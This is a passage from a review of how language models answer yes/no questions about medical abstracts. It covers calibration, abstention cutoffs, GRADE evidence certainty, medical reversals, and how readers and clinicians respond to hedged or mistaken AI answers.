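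The warnings had little effect on average confidence. Even the strongest one lowered GPT-5's by only about a point. Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat this as a failure to recognise uncertainty, but a large drop would have been unjustified because the questions hadn't changed and accuracy stayed about the same. The strongest warning did reduce confident errors, from 18.0% to 13.0% for GPT-4o and from 24.8% to 16.2% for GPT-4o mini.

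Removing the correct option is a better test, and every model did badly on it. GPT-5 abstained only half as often as GPT-4o, but it made less than half as many confident errors because its stated confidence fell to 69% on average. About three-quarters of its wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or less, so software could have caught them by withholding answers at or below that level. The same cutoff would have caught fewer than a third of GPT-4o's wrong answers. But it would probably withhold many of GPT-5's correct answers too, since the model's average confidence on the original questions was only 81%.

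These were multiple-choice questions, not abstracts. "Insufficient information" wasn't quite the right description, because the questions kept all their clinical details and only the answer was missing. A model may therefore have settled for the closest remaining option. The Llama figures can't all be right, because the paper reports more confident errors (82.8%) than errors of any kind (79.8%) for that model. The closest equivalent for abstracts is to delete the sentence that contains the result and see whether the model replies "not stated".

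Explicitly offering "not stated" as a reply helps. *Knowing When to Abstain* reports that adding an option to abstain generally made models more uncertain, while removing key details from the question had a much smaller effect.

### Calibration on trial reports and PubMedQA

*A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities* (Jeon and Lee, 2025) reports some of the worst calibration figures for reading trial reports. Gemma 3 27B and MedGemma 27B were asked to find the sentences in 50 trial papers that met items on the CONSORT reporting checklist. Gemma's average confidence was about 84%, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.777. MedGemma's average confidence was about 83%, with an ECE of 0.742.

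An ECE usually compares confidence with accuracy, but Jeon and Lee's ECEs compared it with a strict score for how closely the extracted sentences matched the experts' choices. That score averaged only 0.06 for Gemma and 0.09 for MedGemma. A model could judge a checklist item soundly, quote a different sentence from the one the expert chose and score close to zero. The weak correlation between confidence and score (0.18 for Gemma and 0.08 for MedGemma) is better evidence that the models' stated confidence was of little use.

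Results on PubMedQA depend heavily on where the confidence comes from. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, measured the label probabilities of three models on the 500 test questions. *HypothesisMed* (2026) describes a system that combines answers from several prompts and includes a separate confidence field. Its evaluation used all 1,000 labelled questions, excluding one unreadable reply from Phi-4-mini.

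| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, trained for the task | 79.6% | 0.040 | Li |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.4% | 0.058 | Li |
| BioGPT Large, uncalibrated | 75.2% | 0.137 | Li |
| Phi-4-mini | 71.0% | 0.633 | *HypothesisMed* |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.3% | 0.657 | *HypothesisMed* |

Phi-4-mini was right 71% of the time, but its average confidence was 10%. Qwen 2.5 7B's average confidence was 24%. The paper advises against treating the confidence field as a probability. By contrast, Li's two best expected calibration errors (ECEs) are good, and the difference between them is within the margin of error.

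Even a perfectly calibrated figure on PubMedQA measures only the chance of matching the label, and some of the labels are debatable.

Li's main test used Evidence Inference, the test set built from reports of randomised trials. A version of Qwen3 4B trained for this task read each paper's abstract and selected passages from the full text, and it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly. Li corrected its probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant before the softmax formula turns them into probabilities. The best constant on separate validation questions was 1.34, which would turn a probability of 95% into 90% if there were only two labels. The correction cut the ECE from 0.037 to 0.017 without changing which answer the model rated most probable.

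Confidence can also appear well or poorly calibrated depending on how correct answers are defined. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) computed confidence on HealthContradict's yes/no health questions from the probabilities of "YES" and "NO". Across six models, the average ECE was 0.057 when the document was medically correct and 0.456 when it was wrong.

That test counts faithfully reporting a wrong document as an error. But the models' answers matched the wrong documents only 57.5% of the time, and judging by the ECE, their average confidence could have been as high as 88%. So they were probably overconfident even if scored on whether their answers matched the document. With wrong documents, withholding the least confident answers lowered accuracy on the remaining answers by one or two points.

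### A rule for withholding

Suppose a wrong answer costs E, withholding an answer costs A, and a right answer costs nothing. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected cost of giving it is (1 − p) × E. The system should answer only if that is less than the cost of withholding:

(1 − p) × E < A

which rearranges to:

p > 1 − A ÷ E

If an error is 10 times as bad as withholding an answer, the confidence threshold for answering is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. If an error is 100 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99%. If an error is no worse than withholding, the system should always answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this way of balancing errors against withheld answers to a 1970 paper by Chow.

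The harm from a wrong answer and the harm from withholding one can be measured in any shared unit, such as minutes of a clinician's time. A false "yes" and a false "no" can also do different amounts of harm. If a false "yes" is 10 times as harmful as withholding an answer, because patients get a useless drug, and a false "no" is 4 times as harmful, the confidence thresholds are 90% for "yes" and 75% for "no".

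The person who takes over may also be wrong, which increases the expected loss from withholding an answer. Suppose reading the abstract counts as a loss of 1, a wrong answer counts as a loss of 10, and the reader is wrong 5% of the time on these difficult cases. The expected loss from withholding is then 1 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.5, and the confidence threshold for answering drops to 85%.

The rule works only if p is accurate. In the example with 200 answers, the 100 answers at 95% confidence all pass the 90% threshold, but 20 of them are wrong. Giving all 100 answers results in a total penalty of 200, compared with 100 for withholding them.

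### Setting the cutoff on held-out questions

Instead of relying on the raw confidence figures, a developer can choose the cutoff using results on held-out questions, which nobody has used to write the prompt or train the model. The developer records the confidence and correctness of each answer, adds up the penalties at several cutoffs, and picks the cutoff with the lowest total. This invented example uses 400 questions and penalties of 1 and 10.

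| Answer only if confidence is at least | Coverage | Errors among answers given | Answers withheld | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (answer everything) | 100% | 52 of 400 (13.0%) | 0 | 520 |
| 80% | 85% | 28 of 340 (8.2%) | 60 | 340 |
| 95% | 65% | 12 of 260 (4.6%) | 140 | 260 |
| 99% | 40% | 4 of 160 (2.5%) | 240 | 280 |
| Withhold everything | 0% | – | 400 | 400 |

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. The best cutoff here is 95% confidence rather than the rule's 90%, because this model is overconfident. Answers with confidence between 95% and 99% are right 92% of the time, so they are worth giving, but those with confidence between 80% and 95% are right only 80% of the time.

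Of the 100 answers with confidence between 95% and 99%, 8 were wrong, but the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. This makes the choice of cutoff uncertain, so the developer should set the cutoff and then check it, unchanged, on another set of questions before relying on it.

In Li's results on Evidence Inference, answering all 1,218 questions gave an error rate of 7.3%. Keeping only the most confident 80% of answers lowered it to 2.6%, and the most confident 35% (427 answers) contained no errors. Evaluators should compare the error rates of different withholding methods at the same coverage, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends, because a system can always look safer by answering fewer questions.

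Withholding answers doesn't help if the confidence measure ranks them badly. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built a system that splits each PubMedQA question into conditions and has a separate model check them against the abstract. They write that abstaining often halves the error rate. But in their table, the error rate did not improve for any of the six models when the system answered only the most confident 80% or 90% of questions. With GPT-5.2, it was 65.0% when the system answered everything and 65.6% when it answered the most confident 80%. Any benefit must have come from withholding far more answers. The errors came mostly from the system rather than from GPT-5.2, which scored 77.6% on PubMedQA in the ClinFusion comparison.

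*Knowing When to Abstain* uses another method, conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible answers instead of one. Suppose that on 90% of the held-out questions, the model gave the correct label a probability of at least 0.20. For a new question, the system keeps every label that reaches 0.20. If "yes" has 0.75 and "maybe" has 0.22, both stay in the set, and the system withholds its answer. If "yes" has 0.90, it is the only label left, and the system answers "yes". About 90% of the sets will contain the correct label, provided the new questions resemble the held-out ones. But the single answers may be right less than 90% of the time, so the developer still needs to count the errors among them.

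### Why a cutoff can fail on new topics

A confidence cutoff that works for questions about heart surgery may not work for questions about rare metabolic diseases. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 32B on medical questions of varying difficulty, without giving it any documents. On licensing exam questions, the model was right 72% of the time, and its answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.78. On specialist questions with ten options, it was right 15% of the time and the AUROC was 0.51, which means its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance.

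The other sources of confidence were no better. On 200 of the specialist questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.39, so the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Agreement across five answers had an AUROC of 0.52, because the model kept repeating the same mistakes. She et al. also tried five ways of correcting the answer probabilities, and the best AUROC was 0.507. Recalibration can correct probabilities that are consistently too high, but it can't add information about which answers are right.

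More recent models had the same problem with stated confidence. Qwen 3.7 Plus's AUROC fell from 0.87 on licensing questions to 0.61 on specialist ones, and GLM-5.1's fell from 0.84 to 0.54. DeepSeek V4 Pro's AUROC was only 0.54 on licensing questions, even though it got 96% of them right, and 0.41 on specialist ones.

A model given an abstract needs less specialist knowledge, so its confidence would probably be more reliable. Still, Li warns that the Evidence Inference model's calibration has not been measured on other questions, wordings or kinds of document.

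The best cutoff for a confidence score can change with wording alone. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that estimate from a language model's internal activity whether a statement is true. For one model, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style of the language. Recalibration reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.34 to 0.14, which is still poor.

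More elaborate methods can depend just as much on the conditions they were developed in. Han and colleagues trained a detector to recognise confident but wrong answers. When the documents were incorrect, its AUROC was 0.72 if its training examples also came with incorrect documents, but only 0.46 if they came from a different condition. Developers can't know in advance which documents will be incorrect in live use.

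The safest response is to set the cutoff using questions from every specialty the system will cover, and to check it again whenever the model, the prompt or the type of study changes. For a new specialty, a clinician can review a random sample of the answers that passed the cutoff. If 3% of such answers are normally wrong, a sample of 100 should contain about three errors. Nine or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the developer should then stop using the cutoff in that specialty until they have reset it. Until a specialty has enough checked answers, a person should read its abstracts.

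### The cost of abstaining too often

Each withheld answer takes up someone's time, and a user who can't wait may turn to a less reliable source. Developers can easily overlook these drawbacks. Abdaljalil and colleagues give abstention a penalty of zero in their analysis, but the rule then sets the threshold at 100%, so the system should answer only when it is certain.

Models can differ widely in how often they decline to answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge*, Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus 22,000 multiple-choice questions about medical figures, such as how often a disease causes a symptom, with "I do not know" as an option. Claude answered 64% of the questions and was right on 61% of those, while GPT-4 answered 96% and was right on 57%.

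Claude withheld 7,995 answers and got 5,422 wrong, while GPT-4 withheld 785 and got 9,177 wrong. By these counts, Claude does better if an error is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a withheld answer. If an error is 10 times as bad, both models do far worse than a system that withholds every answer, because neither was close to 90% accurate on the questions it answered. Across medical disciplines, there was no clear link between how often a model answered and how often it was right.

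Withholding answers can also bias the ones that remain. Suppose a tool counts yes and no answers across 100 abstracts, of which 60 support "yes" and 40 support "no". If it withholds 10% of the yes answers and half of the no answers, the user sees 54 yes and 20 no, and apparent support rises from 60% to 73%. This could easily happen, because abstracts of negative trials often contain hedged or optimistic wording that lowers a model's confidence. Li found a mild version of the problem on PubMedQA, where the trained model's probabilities for "no" were less extreme than its results justified. A single cutoff would then withhold some no answers that were reliable enough to show.

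A developer should report the share of questions the system answers (its coverage) separately for yes, no and maybe, and for each specialty. If the system withholds one label far more often than the others, the developer can set a separate confidence cutoff for each label. Any tool that counts answers across papers should also show how many it withheld.

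## Judging how strong the evidence behind a yes is

A model can justifiably assign high confidence to its reading of an abstract and still report a finding that later studies contradict. The finding's reliability depends on all the other research on the same question, most of which the abstract leaves out.

ARMYDA-3 was the first randomised, placebo-controlled trial of statins for preventing atrial fibrillation after heart surgery, according to the review article *Prevention of Atrial Fibrillation After Cardiac Surgery*. Atrial fibrillation developed in 35% of 101 patients on atorvastatin and 57% of 99 on placebo. The p-value comes to about 0.002, so a model should answer "yes" with high confidence. But STICS, a trial almost ten times as large, later found no benefit from a different statin. *Dose dependent effect of statins on postoperative atrial fibrillation after cardiac surgery*, an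 observational study from Minneapolis, found no benefit either.

| Study | Design | Patients | Rate with statins | Rate without | Correct answer from the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMYDA-3 | Randomised | 200 | 35% | 57% | Yes |
| Hitachi | Observational | 203 | 16% | 33% | Yes |
| Minneapolis | Observational | 1,936 | 31% | 29% | No |
| STICS | Randomised | 1,922 | 21.1% | 20.5% | No |

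If a model read four trial abstracts perfectly and answered "yes" for two and "no" for two, counting its answers would suggest a tie, even if the two studies behind the "no" answers were far larger. Systematic reviewers give larger studies more weight and also judge how well the researchers ran each one.

### What GRADE measures

Reviewers usually rate the certainty of evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They rate all the studies of one outcome together, so a review can have high certainty about a drug's effect on pain and low certainty about its effect on deaths. The last column gives the kind of wording that *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) expects at each level of certainty.

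| Certainty | Meaning | Wording for a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to the estimate | "reduces" |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate | "probably reduces" |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | "may reduce" |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different | "the evidence is very uncertain" |

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies with a low one. Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons. They can also raise it, though this is less common, for instance if an observational study finds a very large effect.

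| Reason for lowering | What it means | How it could apply to statins and atrial fibrillation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in how researchers ran the studies | Doctors who knew which patients were on statins may have looked less hard for atrial fibrillation |
| Inconsistency | The studies disagree by more than chance would explain | In the 18 trials that Li and colleagues pooled, about two-thirds of the variation in results was beyond chance |
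| Indirectness | The patients, treatment or outcome differ from those in the question | The question is about statins in general, but STICS tested only rosuvastatin |
| Imprecision | The confidence interval is too wide | The Cochrane interval runs from 28% less risk to 5% more |
| Publication bias | Studies with disappointing results never appeared | Small trials that found no benefit may be missing |

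The I² statistic measures inconsistency, and Li and colleagues report it as 65.7%. The Cochrane review pooled only randomised trials, so its evidence started with a rating of high and must have dropped two levels to end at low.

Indirectness is the main reason the statin question is still disputed. *The Role of Statins in the Management of Patients* describes an earlier pooled analysis of 12 randomised trials in which atorvastatin cut the risk by 65% and rosuvastatin gave no protection. Another review, *Statin Therapy in Post-Operative Atrial Fibrillation*, still concludes that statins, especially atorvastatin, appear effective. A single abstract can't settle whether the two drugs differ in effect or the small atorvastatin trials exaggerated the benefit.

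A single abstract also can't support a full GRADE rating. *Brain AI Scientist* (2026), a system for psychiatry research, prompts a model to rate one study's inconsistency and publication bias using only the text supplied. A model will fill in both fields, but rating inconsistency requires results from other studies, and rating publication bias also requires information about unpublished studies.

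### When an accepted yes becomes a no

In a medical reversal, better evidence overturns an established practice. For decades, doctors routinely gave beta-blockers, which slow the heart, to patients after a heart attack. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) lists this among standard recommendations that were once correct but have since been withdrawn or narrowed. For patients whose hearts still pump normally, the answer to "Should a patient routinely take a beta-blocker after a heart attack?" has changed from yes to no.

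The early trials did find a benefit, so a model that answers "yes" from one of their abstracts is reporting the result correctly. But most of those trials took place before stents and other modern treatments, and their patients were unlike today's. This is another example of indirectness, which can develop long after a trial is published.

Reversals are fairly common. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 among 1,542 randomised trials (4%) in leading cancer journals over ten years. Most of those trials tested new treatments, but of the 495 that tested established practices, about one in eight led to a reversal.

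A recent negative trial that overturns an earlier "yes" may also be unreliable, so it needs the same checking as the older trial. Systematic reviews had confirmed only 20 of the 64 cancer reversals, and nobody had done a pooled analysis for 41. The researchers had already dropped four other candidate reversals because a review contradicted the trial.

Models often follow outdated advice when a document contains it. Ahmed and colleagues asked models about practices that had changed, first with no document and then with a short statement of the old advice. Llama 3.1 8B switched to a wrong answer on 30% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and Qwen2.5 7B on 37%. With an instruction to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

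A system that reports what an abstract found should follow the document, but the user may assume the answer is current. Supplying dates helps little. In another test, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old evidence the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposedly answering. Qwen2.5 72B switched from the old answer to the current one, as required, in 6 of 50 cases. It switched in all 50 when the prompt stated when the old evidence had stopped applying.

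Comparing the abstract's answer with the model's general knowledge will catch some reversals, but this check is least reliable for recent ones. Claude Opus 4.5 was right about every long-settled reversal in the test and 87% of the recent ones. Searching for newer evidence is safer.

### Giving models the reviewers' own studies

If a model could weigh several studies as well as expert reviewers do, a developer could simply give it all the relevant abstracts. MedEvidence tests whether models can weigh studies this well. Its annotators turned findings from 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions about whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* gave 24 models the studies behind each finding, in full where the text was openly available and otherwise as abstracts.

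The five possible answers were higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" meant the reviewers had analysed the data but couldn't reach a conclusion. "Insufficient data" meant no study had enough data to analyse.

The best model, DeepSeek V3, scored 62.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%, each with a margin of error of about six points. All the models missed the same 53 questions. Recall was best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower", somewhat worse for "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst for "uncertain effect", the label users most need when the evidence is poor.

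Accuracy also fell as the evidence became less certain, probably partly because the labels "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data" are concentrated among the findings with the weakest evidence. A model that avoids those two labels will do badly on those findings even if it otherwise handles weak evidence reasonably well.

Disagreement among the studies seemed to matter even more. DeepSeek V3 was right 92.5% of the time when every study agreed with the review's answer and 41.2% of the time when none did. But DeepSeek V3 also determined which studies agreed, by answering each question from one study at a time, so a study it misread counted as disagreeing. The gap therefore comes partly from these misreadings, and the effect of real disagreement is probably smaller.

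All 24 models gave the wrong answer to a question about methylphenidate, a stimulant, as a treatment for fatigue. The only source was a trial in patients with Parkinson's disease. Fatigue fell significantly in the drug group but not in the placebo group, and DeepSeek V3 concluded that the drug reduced it. The Cochrane reviewers compared the two groups' improvements directly and found no difference.

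An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose fatigue falls by 6 points with the drug and 4 with the placebo, each with a margin of error of 5 points. Only the drug group's fall is statistically significant. But the difference between the two falls is only 2 points, with a margin of error of about 7, so the trial provides almost no evidence that the drug works.

Another question compared daily COVID-19 testing with ten days of isolation for pupils and staff who had been in contact with a case. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". The reviewers had called the effect uncertain because many test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. None of the models gave the reviewers' answer, even though they had access to the full paper.

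To make models reason more like reviewers, the researchers also tried a prompt with instructions to summarise each study's design and patients, grade the study using a standard table of study types, and answer from the summaries. The five weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's performance dropped by nearly 20%, and models still did worse on weaker evidence. One possible reason is that the summaries left out figures the model needed. The table also ranks studies mainly by type, so grading with it wouldn't reveal missing test results in a randomised trial.

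The MedEvidence annotators labelled both "reduces" and "may reduce" as "lower", so the correct answer can leave out the reviewers' hedge. A model could therefore get a perfect score without conveying certainty well.

### Finding the review instead

The models tested in MedEvidence date from 2025 or earlier, but newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. Wang and Chen found that GPT-5 beat the much weaker GPT-4o-mini by only 2% to 6% on questions from systematic reviews.

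In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), Jung, Diniz and colleagues had eight leading models and research agents search the web for evidence and write conclusions, with access blocked to the Cochrane reviews used for comparison. They split each conclusion into single facts and compared these with the review. The best of the eight, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had an F1 score of 0.337. Consumer tools such as Google AI Overview and OpenEvidence, which could find the reviews, scored between 0.361 and 0.522 and sometimes contradicted them.

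These scores understate the tools' accuracy, because a true statement lowers the score if the review doesn't mention it. Two medical experts also agreed only 69% of the time on whether the review supported a fact. It is more worrying that the tools contradicted reviews they could have accessed.

Gumus tested four recent open-weight models on 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. The models searched PubMed and Europe PMC, a similar database, and another language model marked their answers. When the models could find the reviews, they got the direction of the effect wrong in 3% to 7% of attempts. In at least 96% of attempts, they stated a certainty of the evidence within one GRADE level of the review's.

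Whether an answer failed (scored below 0.6 out of 1) depended mostly on whether the model found the review. Answers failed 2.3% of the time when the model had read the review and 29.8% of the time when it had never retrieved it. The few failures after reading the review all came from citation penalties. Gumus didn't control whether models read the review, so harder questions may explain some of the gap, but the gap was still large between attempts at the same question.

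Even so, the models often worded the effect too strongly. Depending on the model, the wording didn't match the certainty of the evidence in 19% to 33% of attempts, usually because it was too confident. This mismatch was most common for low-certainty evidence, at 48%. An answer might say the certainty is low and then state that a treatment "makes little or no difference". A system that shortened such an answer to "no" would remove the stated certainty but keep the overconfidence. However, some readers would accept the "little or no difference" wording, and no physician has yet checked the marking. Gumus also didn't test any leading commercial models.

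### Asking a model to grade the evidence

If there is no review to copy from, a developer might ask the model how strong the evidence is. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, a June 2026 study, suggests that this doesn't work. In the study, 22 open-weight models rated the evidence behind short medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. The typical model was right 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing, and its ratings barely correlated with the correct ones.

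The study also trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while reading a claim. The typical classifier was right 47% of the time. Always answering "low" would have scored 48.5%, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade. The classifiers also tended to rank well-supported claims above weak ones, with a typical AUROC of 0.72, which is better evidence that the internal activity contains a real signal.

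That signal came mostly from vocabulary. A classifier that used only the words of the claim did better, with an AUROC of 0.79, and adding the model's internal activity didn't improve it. When the researcher trained the classifier on two grading systems and tested it on a third, its AUROC fell to 0.52, about the same as chance. It had apparently learned how different sources phrase their claims, so a developer couldn't rely on it for new material.

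The test was also partly unfair to the models. Of the 20,611 graded claims, 19,870 were findings from single trials, ranked by a risk-of-bias score instead of GRADE. The models were given only the claim, without the abstract or the trial's methods, so they had little basis for estimating that score. The study also included no leading closed model. Its results don't rule out that a current model could grade evidence sensibly if given all the studies.

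Together with Gumus's results, they do suggest that a model can usually report a certainty rating that reviewers have published, but that nobody should treat a rating it makes up from a claim as a measurement.

### Keeping certainty separate from confidence

A yes/no system can deal with most of this by recording where each answer comes from:

1. Label every answer from one abstract as a single-study answer, with the study's design and number of patients.
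2. Search for a systematic review with the same population, treatment, comparator and outcome. Check for a newer version, because reviews go out of date too.
3. Copy the review's conclusion and its certainty rating for that outcome, along with the date of its last search.
4. Store the model's confidence in a separate field.

For the Hitachi abstract, the record might look like this. The confidence figure is invented.

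| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Answer from this abstract | Yes |
| Basis | One observational study, 203 patients, one hospital |
| Model's confidence in its reading | 98% |
| Systematic review | Cochrane, 2024: statins may make little or no difference |
| Certainty of the evidence | Low |

The second step needs the most care. In one of Gumus's examples, a model read a 2020 Cochrane review that carried a notice that newer reviews had replaced it. The model didn't look for the newer reviews and reported low certainty, while the current review had high certainty that there was no difference. Software can check for such notices, but a person should confirm that the review matches the question, at least for questions that many users ask.

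If two reviews disagree, as they do about statins, the system should record both and send the question to a clinician. If there is no review, the certainty field should read "not rated" rather than "very low", which is a judgement reviewers reach after examining the studies.

A single score that combines confidence and certainty doesn't show which of the two is low. A score of 60% could come from a well-conducted trial whose abstract was hard for the model to interpret, or from a poor trial whose abstract was easy to interpret. Someone should reread the abstract in the first case and look for better studies in the second.

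## How readers take a one-word answer, and what to show instead

A developer can record the type of study, the certainty of the evidence and the model's confidence, and still show the user only "yes". A user who asks whether a drug reduces a complication usually wants to know whether to take it, so "yes" reads like a recommendation. If the trial excluded people like the user, the one-word answer leaves that out and gives them no particular reason to check.

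A wrong stored answer also reaches everyone who asks the tool that question, whereas a doctor who misreads an abstract misadvises only their own patients. A second opinion won't help if the second doctor uses the same tool. The audience is already large. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information in the past year.

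This route to harm is plausible, but nobody seems to have documented a patient harmed by a one-word answer about an abstract. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on readers and clinicians, and from clinics that use language models.

### What readers think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The researchers recruited 301 Americans online and gave each 40 general-knowledge or trivia questions with a model's answers. In the first experiment, participants read the model's ordinary explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was right. The researchers used AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance, to compare how well these estimates and the model's own answer probabilities, which participants didn't see, separated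 right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers to doubt, but their explanations conveyed little of it. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. When they had to choose an answer themselves, they picked the model's answer 82% of the time.

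In a second experiment, the explanations began with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses where the phrase matched the model's confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers didn't become more accurate, because most of them didn't know enough to find a better answer. A warning is most useful to someone who can check the abstract or ask a person who can.

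The models are old, and the researchers chose many questions that were hard for the models, so the overconfidence could be smaller with current models. A bare "yes" probably gives readers even less indication of which answers to doubt than those explanations did.

### Plain and hedged answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants each answered eight difficult yes/no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half of the questions. One group saw answers without hedges. In two other groups, half of the answers were hedged, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

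People who saw answers with first-person hedges agreed with the system less often and gave more correct answers themselves than people who saw answers without hedges. Impersonal hedges had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges probably helped because the system was wrong so often that any extra doubt was useful. If a system were right 80% of the time, random hedges would fall mostly on correct answers and could do more harm than good.

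*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how much it matters which answers are hedged. When the researchers hedged only the wrong answers, people's acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of right answers hardly changed. When they instead used the model's own uncertainty to choose which answers to hedge, they hedged 29 wrong answers and 13 right ones. Acceptance fell by 16 percentage points on the hedged wrong answers and by 18 points on right answers overall, and neither change was statistically significant.

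Small differences in wording can also have large effects on readers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase | Readers who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

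"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" differ by 32 points, which few people would expect. Some of that gap may be chance, since all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Still, a developer who lets a model choose its own hedges has little control over how readers interpret them. It would be safer to use a few fixed phrases that have been tested on users.

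### Clinicians given wrong advice

Medical training doesn't reliably protect people from being misled by a wrong label. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Like a one-word answer, each suggestion was a single category, taken from a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

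| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers planted the errors at a high rate, 12 out of 40, so these figures don't show how often a real product would mislead anyone.

Language models can have a similar effect, though apparently a smaller one. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence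 interval 8 to 20). All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. About 70% of the doctors chose to use the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Both groups had ChatGPT's advice, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice made accurate decisions far more likely, while wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were unaided. The same review notes that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to check, which is a good reason to show the deciding sentence next to the answer.

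### What clinics have recorded

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined a model built into the patient records of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya in 2024. Doctors reviewed 1,469 visits and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). In 67 of those 115 visits, the harmful recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes. However, in 118 visits, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was gone after the model's advice.

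The reviewers found records of harmful advice and of people accepting it, but they didn't establish whether any patient was injured. The counts also can't be weighed against each other without knowing how serious each case was.

Clinicians can also ignore good advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), a randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of a model's most serious alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. The experts judged the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 72%. The trial found no clear difference in prescribing, but the intervals were wide. The interval for the odds ratio of correct antibiotic use ran from 0.48 to 1.55, which is compatible with considerable benefit or harm.

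### The reports that a fifth of answers were "highly problematic"

In 2026, several news outlets reported alarming results for health chatbots. Houston (2026) wrote in the *Irish Times* that a fifth of the answers in one test were "highly problematic" (*How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*). The figure comes from an audit published in *BMJ Open*, "Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation".

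BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* reports on a February 2025 study in which researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek). The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Of the 250 answers, 20% were highly problematic and 30% somewhat problematic, meaning they could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

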